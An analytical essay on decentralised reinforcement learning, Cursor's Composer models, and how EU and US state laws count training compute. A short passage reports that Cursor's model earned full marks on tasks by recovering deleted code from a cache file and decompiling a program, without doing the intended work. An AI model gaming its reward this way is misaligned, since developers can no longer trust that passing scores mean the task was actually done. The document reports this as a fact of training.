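According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes contributed, but probably far fewer people ran them. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, though the list may be incomplete, and two of the usernames resemble names of the paper's own authors.

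The outside machines used 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster, partly because the system discarded groups whose scores were all the same and kept generating until it had a full batch of useful ones.

Contributors might cheat, for instance by running a smaller model and claiming payment for the larger one. Jaghouar and colleagues used several checks:

1. The worker takes the model's internal values at every 32nd token and submits a compact fingerprint of them. A trusted validator runs the finished text through the real model and compares the fingerprints. This method, TOPLOC, tolerates the small numerical differences between chips but detects a substituted or heavily rounded model.
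2. The validator looks at how likely the real model finds each token. If a smaller model wrote the text, too many tokens will look improbable.
3. A rollout must either reach the maximum length or stop where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%. Otherwise workers could save effort by cutting answers short.
4. A formula based on the worker's address, the round and its number of earlier submissions determines which problems it gets, so it can't choose easy ones.

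Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and the validator tested only a random sample, so most checks finished within a minute. Workers that failed a check lost their stake and their place in the pool.

The checks establish that the right model wrote the text. They protect less against false scores, because workers ran the scoring programs themselves. The validator tested whether a reported score was within the allowed range, but Jaghouar and colleagues describe no step in which it regraded the answer. A wrong answer reported as correct would pass the range test, and training would then reinforce it.

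### Did INTELLECT-2 improve the model?

The gains were small. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on AIME 2024 and 64.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 76.6% and 64.8% for QwQ-32B. It gained 1.7 points on a programming test and 0.5 on science questions, but lost 1.9 on following instructions. The team also tried to teach the model to think for a requested number of tokens, but it didn't learn to do so reliably in the two weeks of experiments.

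AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one more correct answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that rerunning the same test with a different random seed could change a model's score by 5 to 15 points. Running the test on different computers changed one model's score by up to 8 points. The study came out a month before INTELLECT-2 and covered only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so it did not directly test Prime Intellect's result. But INTELLECT-2's reported scores have no margin of error, and the differences on AIME are well within the range that chance could produce.

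Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested ten models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's small distilled models. Only one, DeepScaleR, improved clearly across the tests. Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not yet learned to reason at length, but fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers usually gave larger and more general gains.

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute their small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already had. QwQ-32B was also less stable in training than a DeepSeek model with the same pretrained base, and they suspect the earlier reinforcement learning caused this. If they are right, a small group that downloads a highly trained reasoning model may find it hard to improve by the same method. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that strangers can generate usable rollouts, but weak evidence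 that the training improved the model.

Prime Intellect promotes decentralised training, but it trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a larger run on a conventional central cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report, covers a newer version of the same asynchronous software. Epoch AI thinks the run's success prepares the way for larger decentralised ones, and it may be right.

Cursor gave a stronger demonstration of reinforcement learning over long distances, using machines under contract. While training its model Composer 2, it generated rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each update, the training cluster uploaded only the changes to the parameters, and each distant cluster used them to reconstruct the new model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says the changes compressed to a few gigabytes, even though the model has about a trillion parameters. Sending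 5 gigabytes at 60 megabits per second would take 11 minutes. The distant clusters needed access to shared cloud storage but no direct connection to the training cluster.

Compression like this would have greatly shortened INTELLECT-2's 14-minute broadcasts, but it doesn't make a trillion-parameter model fit on a home computer. At 4 bits per parameter, Composer 2 would still take up about 520 gigabytes.

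### From 1% to a large share of training compute

Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The techniques behind reasoning models changed this around September 2024. Tripling post-training compute then improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and required far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

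Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same overall performance. The total cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million, and post-training's share would rise from 1% to 9%. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate that varies with the test.

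OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many tasks. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model because post-training one the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed more time, experiments and data than the company had while competitors were catching up. Epoch AI doesn't estimate what share of GPT-5's compute went to post-training.

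It does cite an estimate that developers could increase compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training compute would double the total compute budget, so Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to last little more than a year.

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put post-training at about 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at release. They believe OpenAI relied on post-training much more, using one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series and getting 18 months of progress from post-training alone. The page gives no calculation behind these analysts' estimates.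 If they are roughly right, the share varied between developers in early 2026, and some leading developers still used relatively little compute for post-training.

Post-training also has costs that compute figures leave out. Pretraining can draw on text from the internet, but someone has to build most of the tasks for reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel report that the imitation websites where models practise using a browser often cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million. Developers also pay doctors, lawyers and financial specialists to write tasks and explain how to mark the answers.

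Programming tasks are easier to produce automatically because software often comes with tests. Even so, one project got only 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes, less than 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. A group with little money can use free collections, including Prime Intellect's, but leading developers also buy exclusive tasks.

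### GPU-hours and FLOP

Post-training's share of a budget can be much larger than its share of the arithmetic. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, a third of the 6 needed to train on it. But a model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each one, which leaves much of its capacity for arithmetic unused. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so the chip does far more arithmetic for each parameter it reads. This is also why INTELLECT-2's validators could check text much faster than workers could generate it.

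In their study of company spending, Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and at 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. (Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%.) Suppose a developer does 30% of its FLOP in reinforcement learning at 10% of top speed, and 70% in pretraining at 25%. Reinforcement learning then takes 52% of the GPU-hours. The developer could truthfully report reinforcement learning's share of training compute as 30%, measured in FLOP, or 52%, measured in GPU-hours.

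The same ambiguity affects INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5. If the ratio compares actual arithmetic, at 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, the workers generated about 13.5 tokens for every token the trainers learned from, and more than 90% of the output was discarded. If it compares the capacity of the machines, the system could have discarded much less. Jaghouar and colleagues use the term FLOPs but don't explain how they measured the ratio.

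### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

The clearest public example of expensive post-training is Composer 2, a model for writing software that Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor built it on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 but did not say so at launch, and users soon found out. In a reply on 20 March, reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot welcomed the use of its model and said that Cursor had access to it through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial agreement.

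Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor first trained it further on a large dataset of mostly computer code, using next-token prediction as in pretraining. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a copy of its own editor, where the model could read and change files, run commands and search the web. Unlike Tinker's customers, who train small LoRA adapters, Cursor updated all the parameters.

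These tasks required ordinary computing as well as AI chips. Each rollout ran in its own simulated computer, and Cursor's system could manage hundreds of thousands of these computers in each cluster. The 6ND formula does not include this ordinary computing.

Cursor tested whether the extra training on code helped by giving a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after the extra training also scored higher after reinforcement learning. So the extra training provided knowledge that reinforcement learning could use, and a group that can afford only reinforcement learning may get less from it.

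Composer 2 outscored Kimi K2.5 on three tests, with the largest gain on Cursor's own. On CursorBench, which the company built from its engineers' work, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 36.0% for Kimi. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, it scored 61.7%, compared with 47.3% for Kimi in Cursor's measurement and 50.8% in Moonshot's. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, it scored 73.7%. Kimi scored 65.1% in Cursor's measurement but 73.0% in Moonshot's, so the gain there may be very small.

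Cursor also reports that reinforcement learning improved both its model's average attempt and the best of several attempts. Yue and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. Rush suggests in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor's model learned new ways to solve problems. That is plausible, since Cursor used far more varied tasks than most academic experiments. But the evidence comes from the company's own tests, and Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up with the trained ones only when they allowed very many attempts.

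Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, and this time Cursor named the base model at launch. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the new version also started from Kimi K2.5 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. By then the model was solving most of its training problems, so Cursor had to find or create harder ones. In one type of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass.

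Cursor's model found ways to complete tasks without doing the work they were meant to teach. It once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled a program to reconstruct missing code. Both methods would have earned full marks, so Cursor also had to pay for monitoring.

Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, it scored 63 on an index of programming ability, close to the strongest models of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65 at their highest settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Composer 2.5 cost users $0.44 per task, about a tenth of the $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7.

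### How much compute Cursor added

Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, reports that a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 went into the base model and three quarters into Cursor's own training. This split appears to come from Lee Robinson, Cursor's product lead. Cursor itself says of Composer 2.5 that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL".

The 85% therefore includes the extra training on code as well as reinforcement learning. Cursor doesn't define "compute" there, so it might mean FLOP or GPU-hours. It is also unclear whether the figure includes compute used to generate the synthetic tasks, or to run experiments that didn't contribute to the final model.

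Even so, the two percentages imply that Cursor's own training grew quickly. Three quarters of the total is 3 times the compute used for the base model, and 85% is about 5.7 times. Since both models have the same base, Cursor used nearly twice as much compute of its own on the second model, released two months after the first.

The total can be estimated from the size of the base. Digital Applied reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, that gives:

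6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot then trained the model further to make K2.5. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, Cursor's chart attributes 7.5% of the total to K2 and another 7.5% to K2.5. If the extra training used as much compute as K2, the base took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Both sources are secondary, so the following figures are rough estimates. The costs assume H100 chips running at a quarter of their top speed and rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour.

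| Estimate | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 base | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Share added by Cursor | 75% | 85% |
| Cursor's own training | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip time for Cursor's part | $30 million to $61 million | $57 million to $115 million |

Counting only K2's pretraining as the base would halve all the FLOP and dollar figures. If the 85% refers to GPU-hours and Cursor's chips ran at 10% of top speed, compared with 25% for Moonshot's, Cursor's part of the compute for Composer 2.5 falls to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 69% of the total. The dollar figures are even less certain, because Cursor's newer chips and low-precision arithmetic lower the cost per FLOP, while reinforcement learning raises it by using chips inefficiently.

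Under any of these assumptions, Composer 2.5's total training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, although the base model's compute alone is below it. This does not settle whether the law adds the base model's compute to that of the later training.

These amounts far exceed the compute used for the cheap fine-tuning of 2025. An s1-sized job, which trains a 32-billion-parameter model on 25 million tokens, takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Cursor's part of Composer 2.5 would be roughly 7 million times larger, yet both could be described as post-training an open model.

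### Whether Cursor is a moderately resourced group

If a moderately resourced group can spend up to tens of millions of dollars on a model, Composer 2 was near the upper limit of what it could afford, and Composer 2.5 was probably beyond it. Cursor also had advantages that money alone can't quickly buy. Kourabi and Patel point to its users, whose work shows the company which tasks matter and which answers people accept.

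Cursor's partners were large too. Fireworks generated the rollouts for Composer 2. In April 2026, a deal gave Cursor access to SpaceX's hardware and gave SpaceX the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their joint work. SpaceX had bought the company by the end of August. Cursor was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, on a site with the equivalent of a million H100 chips.

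Cursor in late 2026 is therefore no longer an example of what a smaller group can do. Its earlier models show that a company could get close to the frontier in programming without pretraining its own model. But Cursor needed a strong open base model and, by these estimates, several times the compute that had gone into that base. It then decided to pretrain its own model.

### Why leading costs more than following

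Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for only about 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending at three companies. OpenAI spent around $500 million of its $5 billion in 2024 on final runs. Based on their percentages, MiniMax spent about $32 million out of $141 million, and Z.ai about $27 million out of $216 million. If Cursor divided its spending similarly, its whole research programme cost four to ten times as much as its final runs.

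These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so they probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

Total costs can rise while final training runs get smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to match GPT-4.5's performance, but it first had to pay for the experiments that made this possible, and it then had to look for the next improvement.

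Reinforcement learning makes staying ahead more expensive because a model learns little from problems it always solves, so developers have to keep making harder ones. As the success rate falls, more rollouts are wasted. By the earlier calculation, a problem the model solves once in 100 tries takes almost seven times as many attempts per useful group as one it solves half the time.

A group that follows the leading developers can avoid much of this cost by fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, which Hochlehnert and colleagues found more dependable than reinforcement learning for small models. Any fixed level of ability therefore gets cheaper to reach, even as the cost of the best available model rises. A university with $10,000 can train a better model each year, but it can't afford to train the next Composer.

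## How laws count training compute and later modifications

Moonshot and then Cursor trained Composer 2.5, so a law based on training compute needs rules on whether to add the two companies' compute together and which company is responsible for the model.

The EU and three American states have laws with compute thresholds:

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What counts | Who has duties | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
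| EU AI Act | 10^23 for a general-purpose model, 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Pretraining and later training, plus most synthetic data for the higher threshold | Whoever puts the model on the EU market under its own name, and some companies that modify it | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Anyone who trained the model or started its training, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 |
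| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Follows California | Similar to California | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Modelled on California | Similar to California, plus yearly audits of large developers | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

### What counts towards the EU thresholds

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently, but it gives no simple test for identifying them. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, provided one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A smaller model could also qualify if its abilities are unusually broad, and a model trained only to transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

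This threshold of 10^23 FLOP is low enough to affect small groups, since that much compute costs about $70,000 at the rental price Heim and Koessler used. Of the training runs conducted over the internet, Consilience and Covenant-72B exceeded the threshold, while INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B did not.

The provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because providers plan their compute in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training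 starts.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, though the Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that isn't public. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. The same rule covers reinforcement learning. Rollouts are text generated for training, so all of them, including those the developer discards, most naturally count as synthetic data.

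When counting training compute, developers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score a model's attempts. Much of the research spending that Denain and Wu measured would therefore not count.

They can also leave out the compute that trained a teacher model used in distillation, though not the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. Suppose the invented 100-billion-parameter model, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, generates 14.8 billion tokens for a student. That takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the student's developer adds to its total only 1/2,000 of the compute that trained the teacher, or nothing if the answers are already public.

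For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For reinforcement learning, this narrower count can be much lower than the full one. In INTELLECT-2, the machines generating rollouts used 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster, so including rollouts would multiply the count by 5.5.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates them to 18 July 2026, which is probably a misprint, since the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025.) The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

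The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new Act. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one as of April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

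Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

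### When a company modifies someone else's model

If the original provider trains its model further, the European Commission regards the result as the same model. Another company that trains the model further becomes a provider only if this significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this threshold and says that most fine-tuning falls below it.

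In the opening example, a company downloads a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 5 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning. That is 8% of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider. It would become one if it used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 83%.

It would then have to add the original developer's compute to its own, because under the guidelines a developer that starts from existing parameters should include the compute used to train them. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act even though neither company had used 10^25 FLOP itself. This interpretation is reasonable but not certain, because the rule about existing parameters is in an annex on estimating compute, and the section on modifiers covers only models that already have systemic-risk status.

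A modifier that becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk only has to document its own changes and the data it added. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier has to assess and reduce the risks of the finished model.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed limit, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for originals with systemic-risk status and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. A third of Kimi K2.5's estimated training compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that couldn't make that estimate would face a limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, sixty times lower.

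The one-third test also leaves a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. If one company adds 30% to the invented model's compute, the total rises to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If a second company then adds 30% to that total, it reaches 1.01 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. Neither company added a third, and the original developer did none of the extra work. The Commission could still argue that one of the modifications changed the model significantly, because the one-third fraction is only an indicator.

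In July 2025, the Commission expected few modifications to use as much as a third of the original model's training compute, and it called the test mainly forward-looking. By the earlier estimates, Composer 2 used nine times that limit eight months later, and Composer 2.5 used about 17 times the limit.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. A company that modifies another company's model should therefore probably include the original training compute in its total, though neither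 summary addresses this case.

These summaries describe no equivalent of the one-third test. Suppose a developer released an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and a student adapted it for $10. On a literal reading, the student would have helped train a frontier model, but so small a change may not qualify as "material." New York excludes companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but fine-tuning is not on that list.

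The problem is probably still hypothetical. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi-K3.1-Pro, would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP in pretraining, roughly ten times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

According to National Law Review, the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered frontier models and any model distilled from one at a compute cost above $5 million. The state later removed the distillation provision and the cost conditions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law now covers a distilled model only if it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own, so a company could spend $20 million distilling a frontier model and remain well below the threshold.

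All three states place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) reports that California requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency agency. California defines a catastrophic risk partly by the scale of harm from one incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

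Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. In New York, for example, they must publish a transparency report when they release a model. Few moderately resourced groups will reach even this category, because 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million in chip time at Heim and Koessler's price. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

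The revenue test includes affiliates, so a small company can become a large developer when a bigger one buys it. This could soon matter for Cursor, whose planned model with SpaceXAI would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much compute as Composer 2.5. SpaceX's revenue is far above $500 million.

### A proposed treaty with a separate limit for fine-tuning

These laws let developers train models of any size if they meet the conditions. A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would instead prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP or fine-tuning an existing one with more than 10^23 FLOP (Scher et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

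A separate limit on new training solves a problem with already-released models. Many took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could legally fine-tune them if the treaty counted total compute. If it counted only new training against the same 10^24 limit, developers could add a great deal of reinforcement learning to models that are already strong.

The fine-tuning limit would still allow most of the low-compute methods. 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 32 billion active parameters on about 520 billion tokens, 35 times as many as in Covenant-72B-Chat's fine-tuning. The limit would prohibit work on the scale of Composer.

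### Three cases

The table applies the rules to three cases: a LoRA adaptation of Qwen2.5-32B on 25 million tokens, a training run the size of Covenant-72B, and Composer 2.5. The EU results assume that someone puts the model on the EU market.

| | Small LoRA adaptation | Covenant-72B | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^18 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Total including the base (FLOP) | Up to 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^25 |
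| EU AI Act | No provider duties for the modifier | General-purpose model, no presumption of systemic risk | Cursor becomes a provider, with presumed systemic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| MIRI treaty | Within the fine-tuning limit | Within the training limit | About 340 times the fine-tuning limit |

The results for LoRA and Covenant-72B hold. The LoRA adaptation uses about a millionth of the base model's compute, and counting the contributions that Covenant's network discarded would raise the Covenant-72B run's total to only 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

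The result for Composer 2.5 is less certain. Cursor would exceed the one-third threshold even if only a fifth of its compute went into parameter updates. But if the base compute includes only K2's pretraining and Cursor's published percentage refers to GPU-hours, the total falls to about 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption of systemic risk may or may not apply. Cursor could also argue that a model built for programming doesn't match the most advanced general models. It would have to prove this to the Commission, and Composer's general-purpose base would make that harder.

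### Why spreading a run over many sites does not reduce the total

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the top speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed they achieve. If a developer uses several kinds of chip, it averages their speeds, weighted by the number of each.

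Suppose a company trains one model at eight sites, with 2,000 H100 chips at each. Each chip has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% of that speed, the 16,000 chips perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. Each site performs only 3.1 × 10^24, but the company has to report the total, whether the sites are in one city or eight countries, because the formula doesn't include location.

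The state thresholds also apply to the model as a whole. Training abroad doesn't exempt a developer either. The EU's rules cover any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and Crowell & Moring say the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, shows how a law could make reporting depend on where computers are located. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required owners of computing clusters to report them, but only if the machines were in a single data centre and could perform 10^20 operations per second, the speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Splitting a cluster between two buildings could have avoided the duty to report the cluster, but not the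 duty to report a model trained on it.

### Who is responsible when many parties contribute

Adding up the compute is legally straightforward, but someone has to be responsible for the total. If Covenant-72B's 70 participants had shared the work equally, each would have contributed about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, well below even the EU's lower threshold.

The AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The guidelines apply this to joint projects in one short example, in which a consortium has various people or organisations develop a model for it and then releases the model. The provider is then usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case.

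This works well for the training runs so far, because each had a company behind it. A contributor paid to supply servers does not put the model on the market, and neither does a website that hosts a file someone else uploaded.

California's law covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to National Law Review, so the organiser of a distributed training run can be a frontier developer even if it owns no chips. It is less clear whether each contributor has also "trained" the model.

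The revenue condition could exempt a large network from most of the duties. Independent contributors are probably not affiliates of the organiser or of one another, so their revenues would not be combined. A network whose organiser earns little could therefore exceed 10^26 operations without needing a catastrophic-risk framework or, in Illinois, an audit.

The Act would be much harder to apply to a run with no coordinator. Suppose anonymous programmers publish the training software, participants choose the data by vote, and all of them end up with a copy of the model. A participant who then uploads it did only a small part of the work and may not have "developed" the model in the Act's sense. If the upload is unconnected to commercial activity, it may not count as putting the model on the market. The definition's phrase "other body" might cover the network as a whole, but a network with no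 officers, address or bank account can't answer a request for information or pay a fine.

The companies that use the model in products are easier to find. Under the guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. The Commission could try to extend this rule to models whose developers nobody can identify, though the guidelines don't say it would. The company would then have to document training it took no part in.

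### What the open-source exemptions change

Open release removes some of the EU duties. The provider no longer has to write technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based elsewhere. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. None of the exemptions apply to a model with systemic risk, so publishing Composer 2.5's parameters would not exempt Cursor unless it also overturned the presumption that the model has systemic risk.

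For a network of contributors, the most important exemption is probably the one from appointing a representative. Without it, a network based outside the EU would have to name someone in the EU whom the authorities could contact. The exemption covers models below 10^25 FLOP, including those whose responsible party is hardest to identify.

To qualify, the provider must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it, and the provider cannot charge for access. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Paying contributors, as Covenant-72B's network did, seems compatible with these conditions because it involves no charge to the model's users. Pluralis's plan for models owned by their contributors doesn't meet the conditions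 because the company would not publish all the parameters.

The exemption can also cause problems for companies that modify open models. An exempt developer doesn't have to tell them how much compute it used, and the information it must publish may not include the number of training tokens. A modifier that cannot estimate the original model's training compute has to use the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead of a third of that compute. It could then become a provider after a modification that would have been far too small to count if the original developer had published the token count.

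## Whether authorities could still detect and stop a large training run

A law can apply to all the compute in a run, wherever the chips are, but authorities can enforce it only if the developer reports the run or they find it themselves. To find unreported runs, they have relied on the amount of equipment involved. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls compute detectable because advanced training takes "tens of thousands of highly advanced AI chips", too many to buy or use without attracting attention. Low-communication training needs at least as many chips, but they no longer have to be in one building.

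### The argument that authorities would lose track

Kryś and colleagues expect three problems. One is compute structuring, in which a developer divides a run among several providers so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. The name comes from finance, where criminals break up payments to stay below the amount that banks must report. Low-communication methods make this easier because a divided run used to be too slow to be practical. The other two problems are that runs become harder to detect and that there may be no single place where an authority can shut one down.

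Dean Ball applies the first problem to a particular kind of rule in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in his newsletter. "Know your customer" rules, which also come from banking, would make data centres verify who is renting their machines. Checking every customer would be a huge burden, so lawmakers have usually proposed checks only for customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, took this approach. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, and Ball expected the final version to use a compute threshold too. (The rule was still only a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy.)

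Ball objects that such a threshold shows people who want to avoid the checks what to stay below. A developer who can divide a run among several data centres will be too small a customer at each one to be checked. The identity check was supposed to reveal the run, but it happens only after someone has noticed that the run is large.

Ball was unsure whether this would ever be possible. When he wrote, nobody knew whether training would work across data centres with different owners, or on a mix of hardware. Both now work at modest scale. Covenant-72B used servers from dozens of participants, and Google has trained a small model on a mix of faster and slower chips. Ball's premise is therefore stronger than it was in 2024, though the largest run of this kind used only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

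A compute threshold targets a small number of very large training runs, and finding those is much easier than governing all AI computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control over the world's networked computers. That would be true of a policy that tried to govern all AI computing.

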